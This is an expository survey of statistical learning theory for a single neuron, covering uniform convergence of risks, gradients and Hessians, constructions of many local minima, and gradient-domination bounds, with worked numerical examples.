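# Population guarantees for nonconvex empirical risk minimisation: uniform convergence and the analysis of gradient trajectories

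## Empirical risk, population risk and the single neuron

Empirical risk minimisation is the standard way to train a predictive model. The learner collects $n$ examples, each an input $x$ (a list of $d$ numbers) with a label $y$, and looks for the weights $w$ that minimise the model's average loss on those examples, called the *empirical risk*. The goal is a low *population risk*, the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution, but the learner cannot compute this without knowing the distribution. For neural networks, the empirical risk is also a nonconvex function of the weights, so its graph can have several valleys, and gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, only moves downhill from where it starts.

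Theorists have two main ways to prove that a model trained by minimising a nonconvex empirical risk does well on new data. Uniform convergence shows that an empirical quantity, such as the risk, is close to its population value for all weights in a set at once, so it doesn't matter which of those weights the algorithm picks. Trajectory analysis follows the weights the algorithm produces at each step and bounds the risk of those weights alone. Both are easiest to see on a single neuron, which is about the smallest model with a nonconvex risk.

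### The model and its labels

A single neuron outputs $\sigma(w^\top x)$. It takes the inner product of weights and input and passes the result through an activation function $\sigma$, for instance tanh, the logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) or the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. With the squared loss, Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, define the two risks as

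$$F(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(\sigma(w^\top x)-y)^2\big],\qquad \hat F(w)=\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-y_i)^2 .$$

The factor ½ only simplifies the derivative. Here $v$ denotes the weights of norm at most 1 with the smallest population risk, and OPT denotes that risk, $F(v)$.

How much a theorem can promise depends on where the labels come from. In the *realisable* setting a neuron produced them exactly, $y=\sigma(v^\top x)$, and OPT is zero. In the *noisy-teacher* setting $y=\sigma(v^\top x)+\xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has mean zero given $x$. Expand the square in $F$ and the cross term vanishes, which leaves

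$$F(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(\sigma(w^\top x)-\sigma(v^\top x))^2\big]+\mathrm{OPT},$$

with OPT equal to half the noise variance. A learner who matches the teacher's outputs therefore reaches OPT itself. In the *agnostic* setting nothing ties the labels to any neuron. OPT may be large, and the equation weakens to an inequality with a factor 2 in front of both terms, which is one of the places where constant multiples of OPT enter agnostic theorems.

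Recovering a neuron and achieving low risk are also different goals in the agnostic setting. Frei and colleagues give an example in which the labels come from a ReLU neuron $v$ plus "noise" equal to $-\sigma(v^\top x)$. Every label is then zero, so the zero vector is the best choice of weights, and a learner that recovered $v$ would have a large risk.

A related literature starts from the data instead of the model. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) describes the *single-index model*, in which the expected label depends on the input only through one hidden direction $u$: $\mathbb E[y\mid x]=g(u^\top x)$, where $g$ is the link function. The noisy teacher is the case in which $g$ is a neuron's activation, up to the scale of the weights. *Phase retrieval* is the case $g(z)=z^2$. The directions $u$ and $-u$ then give identical labels, so a learner can at best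 recover $u$ up to its sign.

The link need not be known in advance. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithm that gets within a constant factor of the best risk for Gaussian inputs, adversarial label noise and any monotone link satisfying a mild moment condition. Its updates follow a vector field built from the structure of the problem instead of the gradient of the risk. The result does not cover phase retrieval, because the square is not monotone.

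### Splitting the excess risk

Suppose an algorithm stops at weights $w_T$. Adding and subtracting empirical risks gives

$$F(w_T)-F(v)=\underbrace{\hat F(w_T)-\hat F(v)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{\big[F(w_T)-\hat F(w_T)\big]+\big[\hat F(v)-F(v)\big]}_{\text{sampling}} .$$

The optimisation part compares the training loss of the algorithm's output $w_T$ with that of the best neuron $v$. The sampling part measures the gap between empirical and population risk at each of these two points. The gap at $v$ is easy to bound because $v$ does not depend on the sample. $\hat F(v)$ is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean $F(v)$, and for bounded data Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far such an average strays from its mean) makes the difference of order $1/\sqrt n$. This argument fails at $w_T$ because the algorithm used the sample to choose $w_T$, and may have chosen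 it because its loss is lower on the sample than on the population.

Uniform convergence of risk values removes this problem entirely. Suppose $|\hat F(w)-F(w)|\le\varepsilon$ for every $w$ in a set that contains both $v$ and $w_T$. The sampling part is then at most $2\varepsilon$, however the algorithm chose its weights. If $w_T$ is the exact minimiser of $\hat F$ over the set, the optimisation part is at most zero, so $F(w_T)\le\mathrm{OPT}+2\varepsilon$.

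In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet (2007) studied algorithms that stop early, with a training loss within $\rho$ of the minimum. For predictors linear in $d$ weights, with bounded data and weights, they bounded the expected excess risk over the best predictor in the family by a constant times $\rho+\sqrt{d/n}$. When the family can fit the training data exactly, $\sqrt{d/n}$ improves to $(d/n)\log(n/d)$. They advised against using computing time to push $\rho$ far below the sampling error. Their analysis of gradient methods assumes a convex loss, for which running longer makes $\rho$ small. This assumption can fail for a neuron with squared loss, and $\rho$ may then stay large however long the algorithm runs.

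### Rademacher complexity

The sampling error $\varepsilon$ still needs a number. The standard tool, in use for this purpose since about 2000, is *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. For a class $\mathcal G$ and a sample $z_1,\dots,z_n$,

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal G)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_{s}\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,g(z_i)\Big],$$

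where each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by a fair coin. A class rich enough to match any pattern of coin flips can also match the accidents of a particular sample, so its empirical risk says little about its population risk.

The link to the risk gap is an argument called symmetrisation, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, carry out step by step. Imagine a second, independent sample of size $n$. The population risk is the expected empirical risk on that second sample, so the expected worst-case gap is at most the expected worst-case difference between two empirical averages. Swapping the $i$-th example of one sample with the $i$-th of the other changes nothing in distribution, so each term of the difference may take a random sign. Splitting the signed sum in two gives twice the Rademacher complexity. If the loss never exceeds $c$ in absolute value, then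 with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $w$ in the set simultaneously,

$$F(w)\le\hat F(w)+2\,\mathbb E[\mathfrak R]+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $\mathfrak R$ is the complexity of the losses of all the neurons in the set. The same argument, applied to the negated loss, bounds the gap in the other direction.

For neurons the complexity takes only a few lines to compute. Let the weights have norm at most $B$ and the inputs norm at most $B_X$. Start with the bare inner products $w^\top x$. The supremum over a ball is explicit, since the best $w$ points along $\sum_i s_ix_i$:

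$$\mathfrak R=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_i s_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{B\,B_X}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first inequality follows from Jensen's inequality and the fact that the cross terms $s_is_j\,x_i^\top x_j$ average to zero. By the contraction lemma, passing each coordinate through a function of slope at most $\lambda$ multiplies the complexity by at most $\lambda$. If $\sigma$ has slope at most $L$ and the error $|\sigma(w^\top x)-y|$ never exceeds $M$, then the map from the inner product $w^\top x$ to the loss has slope at most $LM$. The complexity of the neuron's loss is therefore at most $LMBB_X/\sqrt n$.

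For a tanh neuron with weights and inputs of norm at most 1 and labels between $-1$ and 1, $L=1$, $M=2$ and the loss is at most 2. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the complexity term is 0.040 and the confidence term is 0.054, so the population risk of every neuron in the ball is at most 0.094 above its empirical risk. Reducing this bound to 0.0094 takes a million examples.

The dimension $d$ does not appear explicitly in the bound, but the bound can still depend on it through $B_X$. An input with $d$ coordinates of size about 1 has norm about $\sqrt d$, so the $1/\sqrt n$ rate becomes $\sqrt{d/n}$, the rate in Bottou and Bousquet's bound. The guarantee is dimension-free only if $B_X$ does not grow with $d$.

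The computation also gives the same result wherever the ball is centred, because moving the centre adds the same fixed vector to every candidate, and that vector's contribution averages to zero over the random signs. Frei and colleagues use a ball of radius 1 around $v$, after proving that gradient descent from zero stays inside it.

### What closeness of values leaves open

The sampling part is therefore under control at every point in the ball, including any point where gradient descent stops, but the optimisation part is not. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2017) point out in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* that the empirical risk can have several local minima even when its values are close to those of the population risk, and that gradient descent can get stuck at stationary points that are not global minima.

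Two functions can be close in value and still have very different slopes and local minima. For small $\varepsilon$, adding the ripple $\varepsilon\sin(w/\varepsilon^2)$ to a smooth bowl-shaped function of one variable changes its values by at most $\varepsilon$, but it changes the slope by as much as $1/\varepsilon$ and creates many small local minima. Mei and colleagues address this by proving that gradients and second derivatives also converge uniformly.

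*Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard* (Síma, 2002) proves that it is NP-hard to find weights for one sigmoidal neuron that bring the total squared training error within a fixed amount of the minimum. For the logistic function, that amount is 1. This is a worst-case result, so efficient algorithms may still succeed on reasonable data. However, any guarantee for an efficient algorithm has to assume something about the data or accept a training error above the minimum.

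### Two examples are enough for a bad minimum

Ripples are a sampling artefact. A neuron can also have a bad minimum that no amount of data removes, and one weight is enough to see it. Take a tanh neuron and two examples: $x=10$ with label 0, and $x=0.2$ with label 0.762, which is almost exactly $\tanh(1)$. The sum of squared errors is

$$E(w)=\tanh(10w)^2+(\tanh(0.2w)-0.762)^2 .$$

The example with the large input calls for $w=0$, the other for $w\approx5$. No weight satisfies both, so the labels are not realisable.

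| $w$ | error on $x=10$ | error on $x=0.2$ | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 0.000 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| 0.28 | 0.985 | 0.499 | 1.484 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.319 | 1.319 |
| 5.005 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.056 | 1.056 |

There are two minima, at $w\approx0.0015$ with value 0.580 and at $w\approx5.005$ with value 1.000, separated by a local maximum of 1.484 near $w=0.28$. The second minimum exists because the tanh saturates. Once $w$ is past about 0.3, $\tanh(10w)$ is practically 1, so the first example contributes a nearly constant error of 1 and almost no gradient. The gradient then comes almost entirely from the second example, which moves $w$ towards 5.

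Gradient descent from $w=0$ finds the better minimum if its steps are small. The slope of $E$ at zero is $-0.305$ and the curvature there is about 200, so with any step size below 0.01 the weight converges to 0.0015. With a step size of 1, the first update lands at $w=0.305$, just past the local maximum at 0.28, and later updates converge to the worse minimum at 5. With small steps, every start below 0.28, including every negative one, leads to the better minimum, and every start above it leads to the worse one. A trajectory analysis is appealing here because, for gradient descent started at zero with small steps, it only has to cover the interval between 0 and 0.0015.

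Now let a distribution produce each of the two examples with probability one half. The population risk is $E(w)/4$, which has the same two minima, with values 0.145 and 0.250. As $n$ grows, the sampling part of the excess risk goes to zero, and for a run that ended near $w=5$ the optimisation part tends to about 0.105. Uniform convergence holds, but at $w=5$ it implies only that the population risk is as bad as the training loss. Restricting the norm of $w$ to 1 does not help in general, since with inputs of 100 and 2 in place of 10 and 0.2 the bad minimum is at $w\approx0.5$.

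### Exponentially many minima

The same mechanism can produce many more local minima in higher dimensions. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1995), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, proved that the training error of a single neuron on $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions can have $\lfloor n/d\rfloor^d$ distinct local minima. Their theorem covers every loss and activation whose composition is continuous and bounded, such as the squared loss with tanh or the logistic function.

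The proof begins with one weight $w$ and one example, whose loss has a minimum somewhere to the right of zero and flattens out further along. A second example has the same label and a far larger input, so its minimum is much nearer to zero, where the first example's loss barely changes. Near the first example's minimum, the second example's loss has flattened and adds only a constant. The total loss therefore has both minima, and repeating the step gives $n$ minima from $n$ examples. For $d$ weights, the construction places $\lfloor n/d\rfloor$ such examples on each coordinate axis. The total loss is then a sum of $d$ separate one-dimensional curves, and any choice of one minimum per axis is a local minimum of the whole, which gives $\lfloor n/d\rfloor^d$ local minima. Ten examples in two dimensions give 25, and a hundred examples in twenty dimensions give $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion.

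This result concerns specially built data, in which the inputs lie on the axes, their sizes differ enormously, and no weight vector fits the labels. The last condition is essential, as Auer and colleagues also proved. Suppose the activation is monotone and some weight $w_0$ fits every example, so that $y_i=\sigma(w_0x_i)$. As $w$ moves towards $w_0$ from any starting point, each product $wx_i$ moves towards $w_0x_i$, so by monotonicity no output moves away from its label and no term of the error grows. If $\sigma$ is strictly increasing and some input is nonzero, the total error strictly falls as $w$ approaches $w_0$, and $w_0$ is the only minimum. In the two-example neuron, if the first label is changed from 0 to 1, $w=5$ fits the data almost exactly and the valley near zero disappears. With $d$ weights, the same argument holds along the straight line from any point to $w_0$.

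Both hypotheses matter. A ReLU is monotone but flat on one side. If all inputs are positive, every negative weight gives zero output and zero gradient, so gradient descent started there never moves, even on realisable data. In phase retrieval, the activation is not monotone. With one weight, the error is proportional to $(w^2-w_0^2)^2$, which has two equally good minima at $\pm w_0$ and a local maximum at zero, where the gradient also vanishes. Zero is a helpful starting point for the tanh neuron, but here it is the only one from which gradient descent is sure to fail.

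One remedy is to change the loss. For any increasing differentiable activation, Auer and colleagues define a *matching loss* whose gradient on an example is $(\sigma(w^\top x)-y)\,x$, which is the squared-loss gradient without the factor $\sigma'(w^\top x)$ that vanishes under saturation. Its Hessian, $\sigma'(w^\top x)\,xx^\top$, is positive semidefinite, so the training error is convex for any labels. For the logistic function, the matching loss is the logarithmic loss. In the two-example neuron it has a single minimum, again near 0.0015. But when the labels are agnostic, the minimiser of the matching loss need not minimise the squared loss, so a guarantee in terms of OPT needs a further argument.

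Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, show that in the worst case most local minima can be substantially worse than the best. They also extend the construction to the ReLU, which the 1995 theorem does not cover. In their data each coordinate has one good minimum and one bad one. A random start must land on the good side in every coordinate, so the probability of starting in a suboptimal basin tends to 1 exponentially fast in $d$, even though some weight vector has arbitrarily small error.

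Auer and colleagues left open whether the number of local minima grows exponentially for natural data. The sharpest answer so far is for Gaussian inputs. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, derived a formula for the exponential growth rate of the expected number of local minima as $n$ and $d$ grow with $n/d$ fixed above 1. They also gave conditions under which that rate is zero. When the population risk has a unique minimiser, those conditions typically hold once $n/d$ exceeds a constant.

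## Uniform convergence of gradients and Hessians

Gradient descent stops where the gradient of the empirical risk, its vector of first derivatives, is zero. These *stationary points* include minima, maxima and saddle points. A bound on risk values does little to locate them, as the ripple in the previous section showed, so landscape theorems compare the gradients and Hessians of the empirical and population risks. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in every direction.

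Close gradients restrict where stationary points can be, but close Hessians are also needed to restrict their number and type, as an example in one variable shows. The bowl $w^2/2$ has slope $w$. Adding the ripple $10\varepsilon^2\sin(w/\varepsilon)$ changes the slope by at most $10\varepsilon$, so every stationary point of the sum lies within $10\varepsilon$ of zero. But the ripple changes the curvature by as much as 10, and the sum has seven stationary points in that interval, four of them minima. With a ripple one twentieth as high, the curvature stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so the sum has only one stationary point, a minimum.

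### The basic step

Suppose the population gradient has norm at least $\varepsilon$ outside some region, and the two gradients differ by less than $\varepsilon$ everywhere. By the triangle inequality, outside the region

$$\|\nabla\hat F(w)\|\;\ge\;\|\nabla F(w)\|-\|\nabla\hat F(w)-\nabla F(w)\|\;>\;0,$$

so the empirical risk has no stationary point there.

Suppose the region is a ball in which the population risk has curvature at least $\kappa$ in every direction. If the Hessians differ by less than $\kappa$ in operator norm (the largest difference in curvature over all directions) throughout the ball, the empirical risk also curves upwards in every direction, so it is strictly convex on the ball and has at most one stationary point there. The empirical risk has exactly one if its gradient points outwards everywhere on the ball's boundary, because its lowest point in the ball then lies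 in the interior.

Nothing in this argument is random. Probability enters only in bounding the two gaps.

### How fast the derivatives converge

Mei and colleagues bound both gaps for a general loss with $p$ weights (a single neuron has $p=d$), over all weight vectors of norm at most $r$. They make three assumptions.

- The gradient of the loss on a random example, minus its mean, is *sub-Gaussian*: in any direction its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$.
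- The curvature of the loss on a random example is *sub-exponential*: its tails fall off at least as fast as an exponential's, at scale $\tau^2$.
- The population Hessian is bounded at one point, and the Hessian of the loss changes at a limited rate as the weights move. The limit may grow like any fixed power of $p$.

The tail conditions differ because, for a neuron, the gradient is a bounded number times $x$, while the Hessian is a bounded number times $xx^\top$, and the square of a Gaussian variable has exponential tails.

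Under these assumptions, once $n\ge Cp\log p$, each of the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\sup_{\|w\|\le r}\|\nabla\hat F-\nabla F\|\le\tau\sqrt{\frac{Cp\log n}{n}},\qquad \sup_{\|w\|\le r}\|\nabla^2\hat F-\nabla^2F\|_{\rm op}\le\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{Cp\log n}{n}} .$$

The number $C$ depends on $p$ and $n$ not at all, and on $r\tau/\delta$ only through a logarithm.

Mei and colleagues first cover the ball with at most $(3r/\rho)^p$ points, so that every weight vector lies within $\rho$ of one of them. At one of these points and in a single direction, the gradient gap is an average of $n$ independent terms, and it exceeds $t$ with probability at most $e^{-nt^2/2\tau^2}$. Checking $6^p$ directions is enough to control the gap's norm up to a factor of 2. The union bound then multiplies the failure probability by the number of point-direction pairs, which is about $e^{p\log(18r/\rho)}$.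 The product is small once $t$ is a sufficiently large multiple of $\tau\sqrt{p\log(r/\rho)/n}$, which is why $p$ appears in the rate.

Between grid points the gradient changes by at most $\rho$ times the largest Hessian norm, which the third assumption controls on average. Choosing $\rho$ smaller than $1/(np)$ by a suitable power of $p$ makes this change negligible. The fine grid adds only a factor of $\log n$ to the bound. The proof for the Hessian follows the same steps, with Bernstein's inequality (a tail bound for averages of sub-exponential variables) in place of the Gaussian tail bound.

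### Matching stationary points, and saddles

When both gaps are small, the basic step extends to risks with many stationary points. This extension assumes that the population risk is *strongly Morse*, meaning that its gradient norm exceeds $\varepsilon$ on the boundary of the ball and that, wherever its gradient norm is at most $\varepsilon$, every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least $\eta$ in absolute value. Mei and colleagues prove that if $n$ exceeds a constant times $p\log n\cdot\max(\tau^2/\varepsilon^2,\tau^4/\eta^2)$, the stationary points of the empirical and population risks correspond one to one. Paired points have the same number of negative Hessian eigenvalues, so minima pair with minima and saddles with saddles. With somewhat more data and bounded third derivatives, paired points are at most $(2\tau/\eta)\sqrt{Cp\log n/n}$ apart.

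The proof splits the set where the population gradient has norm below $\varepsilon$ into connected pieces. No piece can hold two stationary points. If one did, the function $\tfrac12\|\nabla F\|^2$ would have two zeros in the piece and a saddle between them. At that saddle $\nabla^2F\,\nabla F=0$ with $\nabla F\neq0$, so the Hessian would have a zero eigenvalue, which the Morse condition rules out. The proof then continuously deforms $\nabla F$ into $\nabla\hat F$. Because the deformed gradient never vanishes on the boundary of a piece, a theorem of differential topology implies that the count of stationary points inside, each weighted by the sign of its Hessian determinant, does not change. All the signs within a piece agree, so the unweighted count does not change either.

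The Morse condition is stronger than a learner usually needs. A *strict saddle* is a stationary point with at least one direction of clearly negative curvature, regardless of the curvature in other directions. If the lowest eigenvalue of the population Hessian there is $-\eta$ and the empirical and population Hessians differ by less than $\eta/2$, the empirical risk still has a direction of negative curvature nearby, so it has no local minimum there.

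Phase retrieval, where the label is $(v^\top x)^2$, needs this weaker condition. For Gaussian inputs and a unit vector $v$, the population gradient is $6\|w\|^2w-2w-4(w^\top v)v$. It vanishes at $\pm v$, at zero, and at every $w$ orthogonal to $v$ with $\|w\|^2=1/3$. When $d\ge3$, these orthogonal points form a circle or sphere along which the curvature is zero, so the risk is not Morse. Each of them is still a strict saddle, because the curvature in the direction of $v$ is $-4$. Extending these results to the empirical risk requires a separate argument, since the gradient on one example is a fourth-degree polynomial in the input and not sub-Gaussian.

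Mei and colleagues apply the weaker argument to a different problem, finding the centres of two equally likely Gaussian clusters by maximum likelihood. Swapping the two centres doesn't change the population risk, so it has two equally good minima. It also has a saddle where both estimated centres are at the midpoint between the true ones. With at least a constant times $d\log d$ examples, the empirical risk has exactly two local minima within a fixed distance of that saddle. A trust-region method, which uses curvature to choose its steps, reaches one of them from any starting point in that neighbourhood. In their simulations, plain gradient descent also found only two minima.

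### A single neuron with binary labels

For the single neuron, Mei and colleagues take labels that equal 1 with probability $\sigma(v^\top x)$ and 0 otherwise. This is a noisy-teacher setting, since the expected label is the teacher's output. The teacher's weights $v$ may have norm up to $r/3$. The activation $\sigma$ must be strictly increasing with three bounded derivatives, such as the logistic function. The inputs must have mean zero, be sub-Gaussian with parameter $\tau^2$, and have variance at least $\gamma\tau^2$ in every direction.

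The population risk comes first. The label noise averages out, which leaves

$$\langle\nabla F(w),w-v\rangle=\mathbb E\big[(\sigma(w^\top x)-\sigma(v^\top x))\,\sigma'(w^\top x)\,(w-v)^\top x\big].$$

Because $\sigma$ is increasing, the first and last factors always have the same sign, so the expectation cannot be negative. This is the average version of the straight-line argument of Auer and colleagues for realisable data. For a positive lower bound, keep only the inputs for which $w^\top x$ and $v^\top x$ both lie in $[-s,s]$. There the slope of $\sigma$ is at least some $\ell>0$, and the product is at least $\ell^2((w-v)^\top x)^2$. If $s$ is a large enough multiple of $r\tau$, the discarded inputs carry less than half of the variance, so

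$$\langle\nabla F(w),w-v\rangle\ge T\|w-v\|^2,\qquad T=\tfrac12\ell^2\gamma\tau^2 .$$

The dimension does not appear in $T$, because the argument uses only the inner products of $x$ with $w$ and $v$.

Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between the empirical and population gradients over the ball. Then $\langle\nabla\hat F(w),w-v\rangle$ is positive whenever $\|w-v\|>\Delta/T$, so moving towards $v$ lowers the empirical risk. Every stationary point of the empirical risk therefore lies within $\Delta/T$ of the teacher $v$, and no minimum lies on the edge of the search ball. The population risk also has positive curvature in every direction on a ball of fixed radius around $v$, and by the Hessian bound so does the empirical risk.

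The theorem follows. If $n\ge C_1d\log d$, then with high probability:

- The empirical risk has one local minimum in the ball, $\hat w$, which is also the global one.
- Gradient descent with a small constant step converges to it geometrically from any start within $2r/3$ of $v$, at a rate that does not depend on $d$ or $n$.
- The estimation error satisfies $\|\hat w-v\|\le C_2\sqrt{d\log n/n}$.

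Zero is always an allowed starting point, because $\|v\|\le r/3$, but a start near the far edge of the ball may not be.

Mei and colleagues leave $C_1$ and $C_2$ unspecified, so numbers for $d=1000$ need further assumptions. For a logistic neuron with standard Gaussian inputs and a teacher of norm 1, the population gradient at $w=0$ has norm 0.052. The sampling noise in the empirical gradient there has a typical norm of $0.125\sqrt{d/n}$. The last column of the table bounds the estimation error if $C_2=1$.

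| $n$ | $n/(d\log d)$ | gradient noise at $w=0$ | $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 0.088 | 1.95 |
| 6,900 | 1.0 | 0.048 | 1.13 |
| 20,000 | 2.9 | 0.028 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 14.5 | 0.013 | 0.34 |
| 1,400,000 | 203 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

The basic step rules out a stationary point at zero only when the noise is below 0.052, which requires about 5,900 examples. With fewer examples the argument fails, but zero may still not be stationary. The error bound is informative only when it is below 1, the error of the zero vector, which requires about 9,100 examples.

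The constants in the proof are far worse. With a search radius of 3 and 95% confidence, the covering argument needs roughly 40 million examples to guarantee a gradient gap below 0.052 over the whole ball, even with the smallest $\tau$ the assumption could allow. The theorem is therefore best read as a statement about scaling.

The simulations support that scaling. For a logistic neuron with a teacher of norm 3, Mei and colleagues generated 100 datasets for each pair of $n$ and $d$ and ran projected gradient descent from ten random starts on each. They counted a dataset as a success if the ten runs ended at nearly the same point. The success rate rose sharply from 0 to 1 as $n$ passed a threshold of roughly $d\log d$. Runs that disagreed often ended on the edge of the ball. With a teacher of norm 1, the estimation error scaled as $\sqrt{d/n}$, without the logarithm. At $n=20d$, convergence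 was geometric and about equally fast in every dimension tried. Random starts also converged together on a real credit dataset with 690 entries and 14 attributes, which may not come from a teacher neuron.

This theorem depends heavily on the noisy teacher. The two-example tanh neuron of the previous section has a population risk with a bad minimum near $w=5$. Gradients and Hessians converge there too, so the empirical risk of a large sample also has the bad minimum. A later section explains how a trajectory proof for the same neuron can avoid such a region without removing it.

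### When only a few weights matter

If $n$ is smaller than $d$, the bound of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ on the gradient gap is too weak to be useful. Mei and colleagues get around this when the teacher has at most $s_0$ nonzero weights. They add a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, which favours sparse solutions, and they compare gradients only along the line towards the teacher:

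$$\frac{|\langle\nabla\hat F(w)-\nabla F(w),\,w-v\rangle|}{\|w-v\|_1}\;\le\;\text{constant}\times\sqrt{\frac{\log(nd)}{n}}\qquad\text{for all }w\neq v\text{ in the ball.}$$

The bound now depends on the dimension only through a logarithm. The gradient depends on $w$ only through $w^\top x$, so symmetrisation and contraction reduce the problem to bounding the largest coordinate of a random signed sum of inputs. This sum has $d$ Gaussian-like coordinates, and the largest grows only as $\sqrt{\log d}$. The result additionally assumes that the inputs have a density and bounded coordinates, and that the activation's slope decays at least as fast as $1/|t|$.

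With $n\ge Cs_0\log d$ and $\lambda$ of order $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, every stationary point of the penalised risk lies within a constant times $\sqrt{s_0\log d/n}$ of the teacher. Guaranteeing a unique minimum takes more data, of order $s_0\log^2d$. For $d=1000$ and $s_0=10$ nonzero weights, $s_0\log d$ is 69 and $s_0\log^2d$ is 477, compared with 6,900 for $d\log d$. Mei and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm provably finds the minimum. Their runs from random starts did converge to the same point on a colon-cancer dataset with 62 tissue samples and 2,000 gene measurements.

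### Gradient domination

A covering proof pays for the dimension even when all the weights and inputs have small norm, because a ball in $p$ dimensions needs exponentially many grid points. Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, removed this cost for smooth losses. They also dropped the Hessian, replacing it with a property called *gradient domination*: for some $\mu>0$ and some $\alpha$ between 1 and 2,

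$$F(w)-F(v)\le\mu\,\|\nabla F(w)\|^\alpha\qquad\text{for all }w\text{ in the set.}$$

Every stationary point of such a risk is a global minimum, though the risk need not be convex. The case $\alpha=2$ is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which dates from 1963. If $\Delta$ is again the largest gradient gap, then for every $w$ in the set

$$F(w)-\mathrm{OPT}\le\mu\big(\|\nabla\hat F(w)\|+\Delta\big)^\alpha .$$

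The right-hand side does not depend on how the learner found $w$, so the guarantee holds for any algorithm that reaches a point of the set with a small training gradient, including gradient descent, multi-pass stochastic methods and algorithms no one has analysed. The learner can also compute $\|\nabla\hat F(w)\|$ and stop when it is as small as $\Delta$. The learner cannot compute the optimisation part of the excess risk, $\hat F(w)-\hat F(v)$, because $v$ is unknown.

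For a neuron with a noisy teacher, gradient domination follows in two lines. Suppose the weights have norm at most $B$, the inputs have norm at most $B_X$, and the slope of $\sigma$ lies between $c>0$ and $C$ on the interval $[-BB_X,BB_X]$. Then $(\sigma(w^\top x)-\sigma(v^\top x))^2$ is at most $C/c$ times the product inside the expectation for $\langle\nabla F(w),w-v\rangle$ above. The excess risk is half the mean of that square, and $\|w-v\|\le2B$, so

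$$F(w)-F(v)\le\frac{C}{2c}\,\langle\nabla F(w),w-v\rangle\le\frac{BC}{c}\,\|\nabla F(w)\| .$$

This is the case $\alpha=1$. If the inputs have variance at least $\lambda_{\min}$ in every direction, then $\langle\nabla F(w),w-v\rangle\ge c^2\lambda_{\min}\|w-v\|^2$, and combining the two inequalities gives $\alpha=2$ with $\mu=C/(2c^3\lambda_{\min})$.

Some population condition of this kind is necessary. For the two-example neuron, no $\mu$ works, because the gradient vanishes near $w=5$ while the excess risk there is 0.105.

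### A gradient bound without the dimension

To bound $\Delta$, Foster and colleagues extend Rademacher complexity from numbers to vectors:

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E_s\sup_w\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^ns_i\nabla\ell_i(w)\Big\| ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Symmetrisation works as before, so the expected value of $\Delta$ is at most twice the expected complexity.

The gradient of a neuron's loss on one example is $a_i(w^\top x_i)\,x_i$, a number that depends on $w$ times a vector that does not. Foster and colleagues prove a chain rule that separates the two factors. If $|a_i|$ never exceeds $A$ and its slope never exceeds $A'$, the rule and the contraction lemma bound the signed sum of gradients by

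$$2\,(A'BB_X+A)\;\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_is_ix_i\Big\|\le2\,(A'BB_X+A)\,B_X\sqrt n .$$

Dividing by $n$ gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ with no $d$ in it.

For a logistic neuron with weights and inputs of norm at most 1 and binary labels, $A=4/27$, $A'$ is about 0.077 and $BC/c$ is 1.27. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, all weights in the ball satisfy

$$F(w)-\mathrm{OPT}\le1.27\,\|\nabla\hat F(w)\|+0.016 ,$$

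whether the inputs have ten coordinates or ten million. A neuron with zero weights already has an excess risk of at most 0.027 in this problem, so the bound is informative but not by much. With a million examples the last term falls to 0.0016.

Gradient descent reaches a small training gradient in few steps here. The empirical risk starts at 1/8 for zero weights, and its curvature is at most 0.077. With a step size of 13, each step lowers the risk by at least 6.5 times the squared gradient norm, so within about 120 steps some iterate has a gradient norm below 0.013. Nothing so far guarantees that the iterates stay inside the ball. To address this, Foster and colleagues add a penalty proportional to $\|w\|^2$. They prove that every stationary point of the penalised empirical risk, wherever it lies, has an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithmic factors.

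For unit-norm inputs that vary about equally in all directions, $\lambda_{\min}$ is about $1/d$, and the case $\alpha=2$ gives an excess risk of order $d/n$. To reach an excess risk of $\varepsilon$, the learner then needs a constant times $1/\varepsilon^2$ or $d/\varepsilon$ examples, whichever is smaller. For $d=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000 and $d/\varepsilon$ is 100,000, so the dimension-free bound is better. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, they are 100 million and 10 million, so the $d/\varepsilon$ bound is better.

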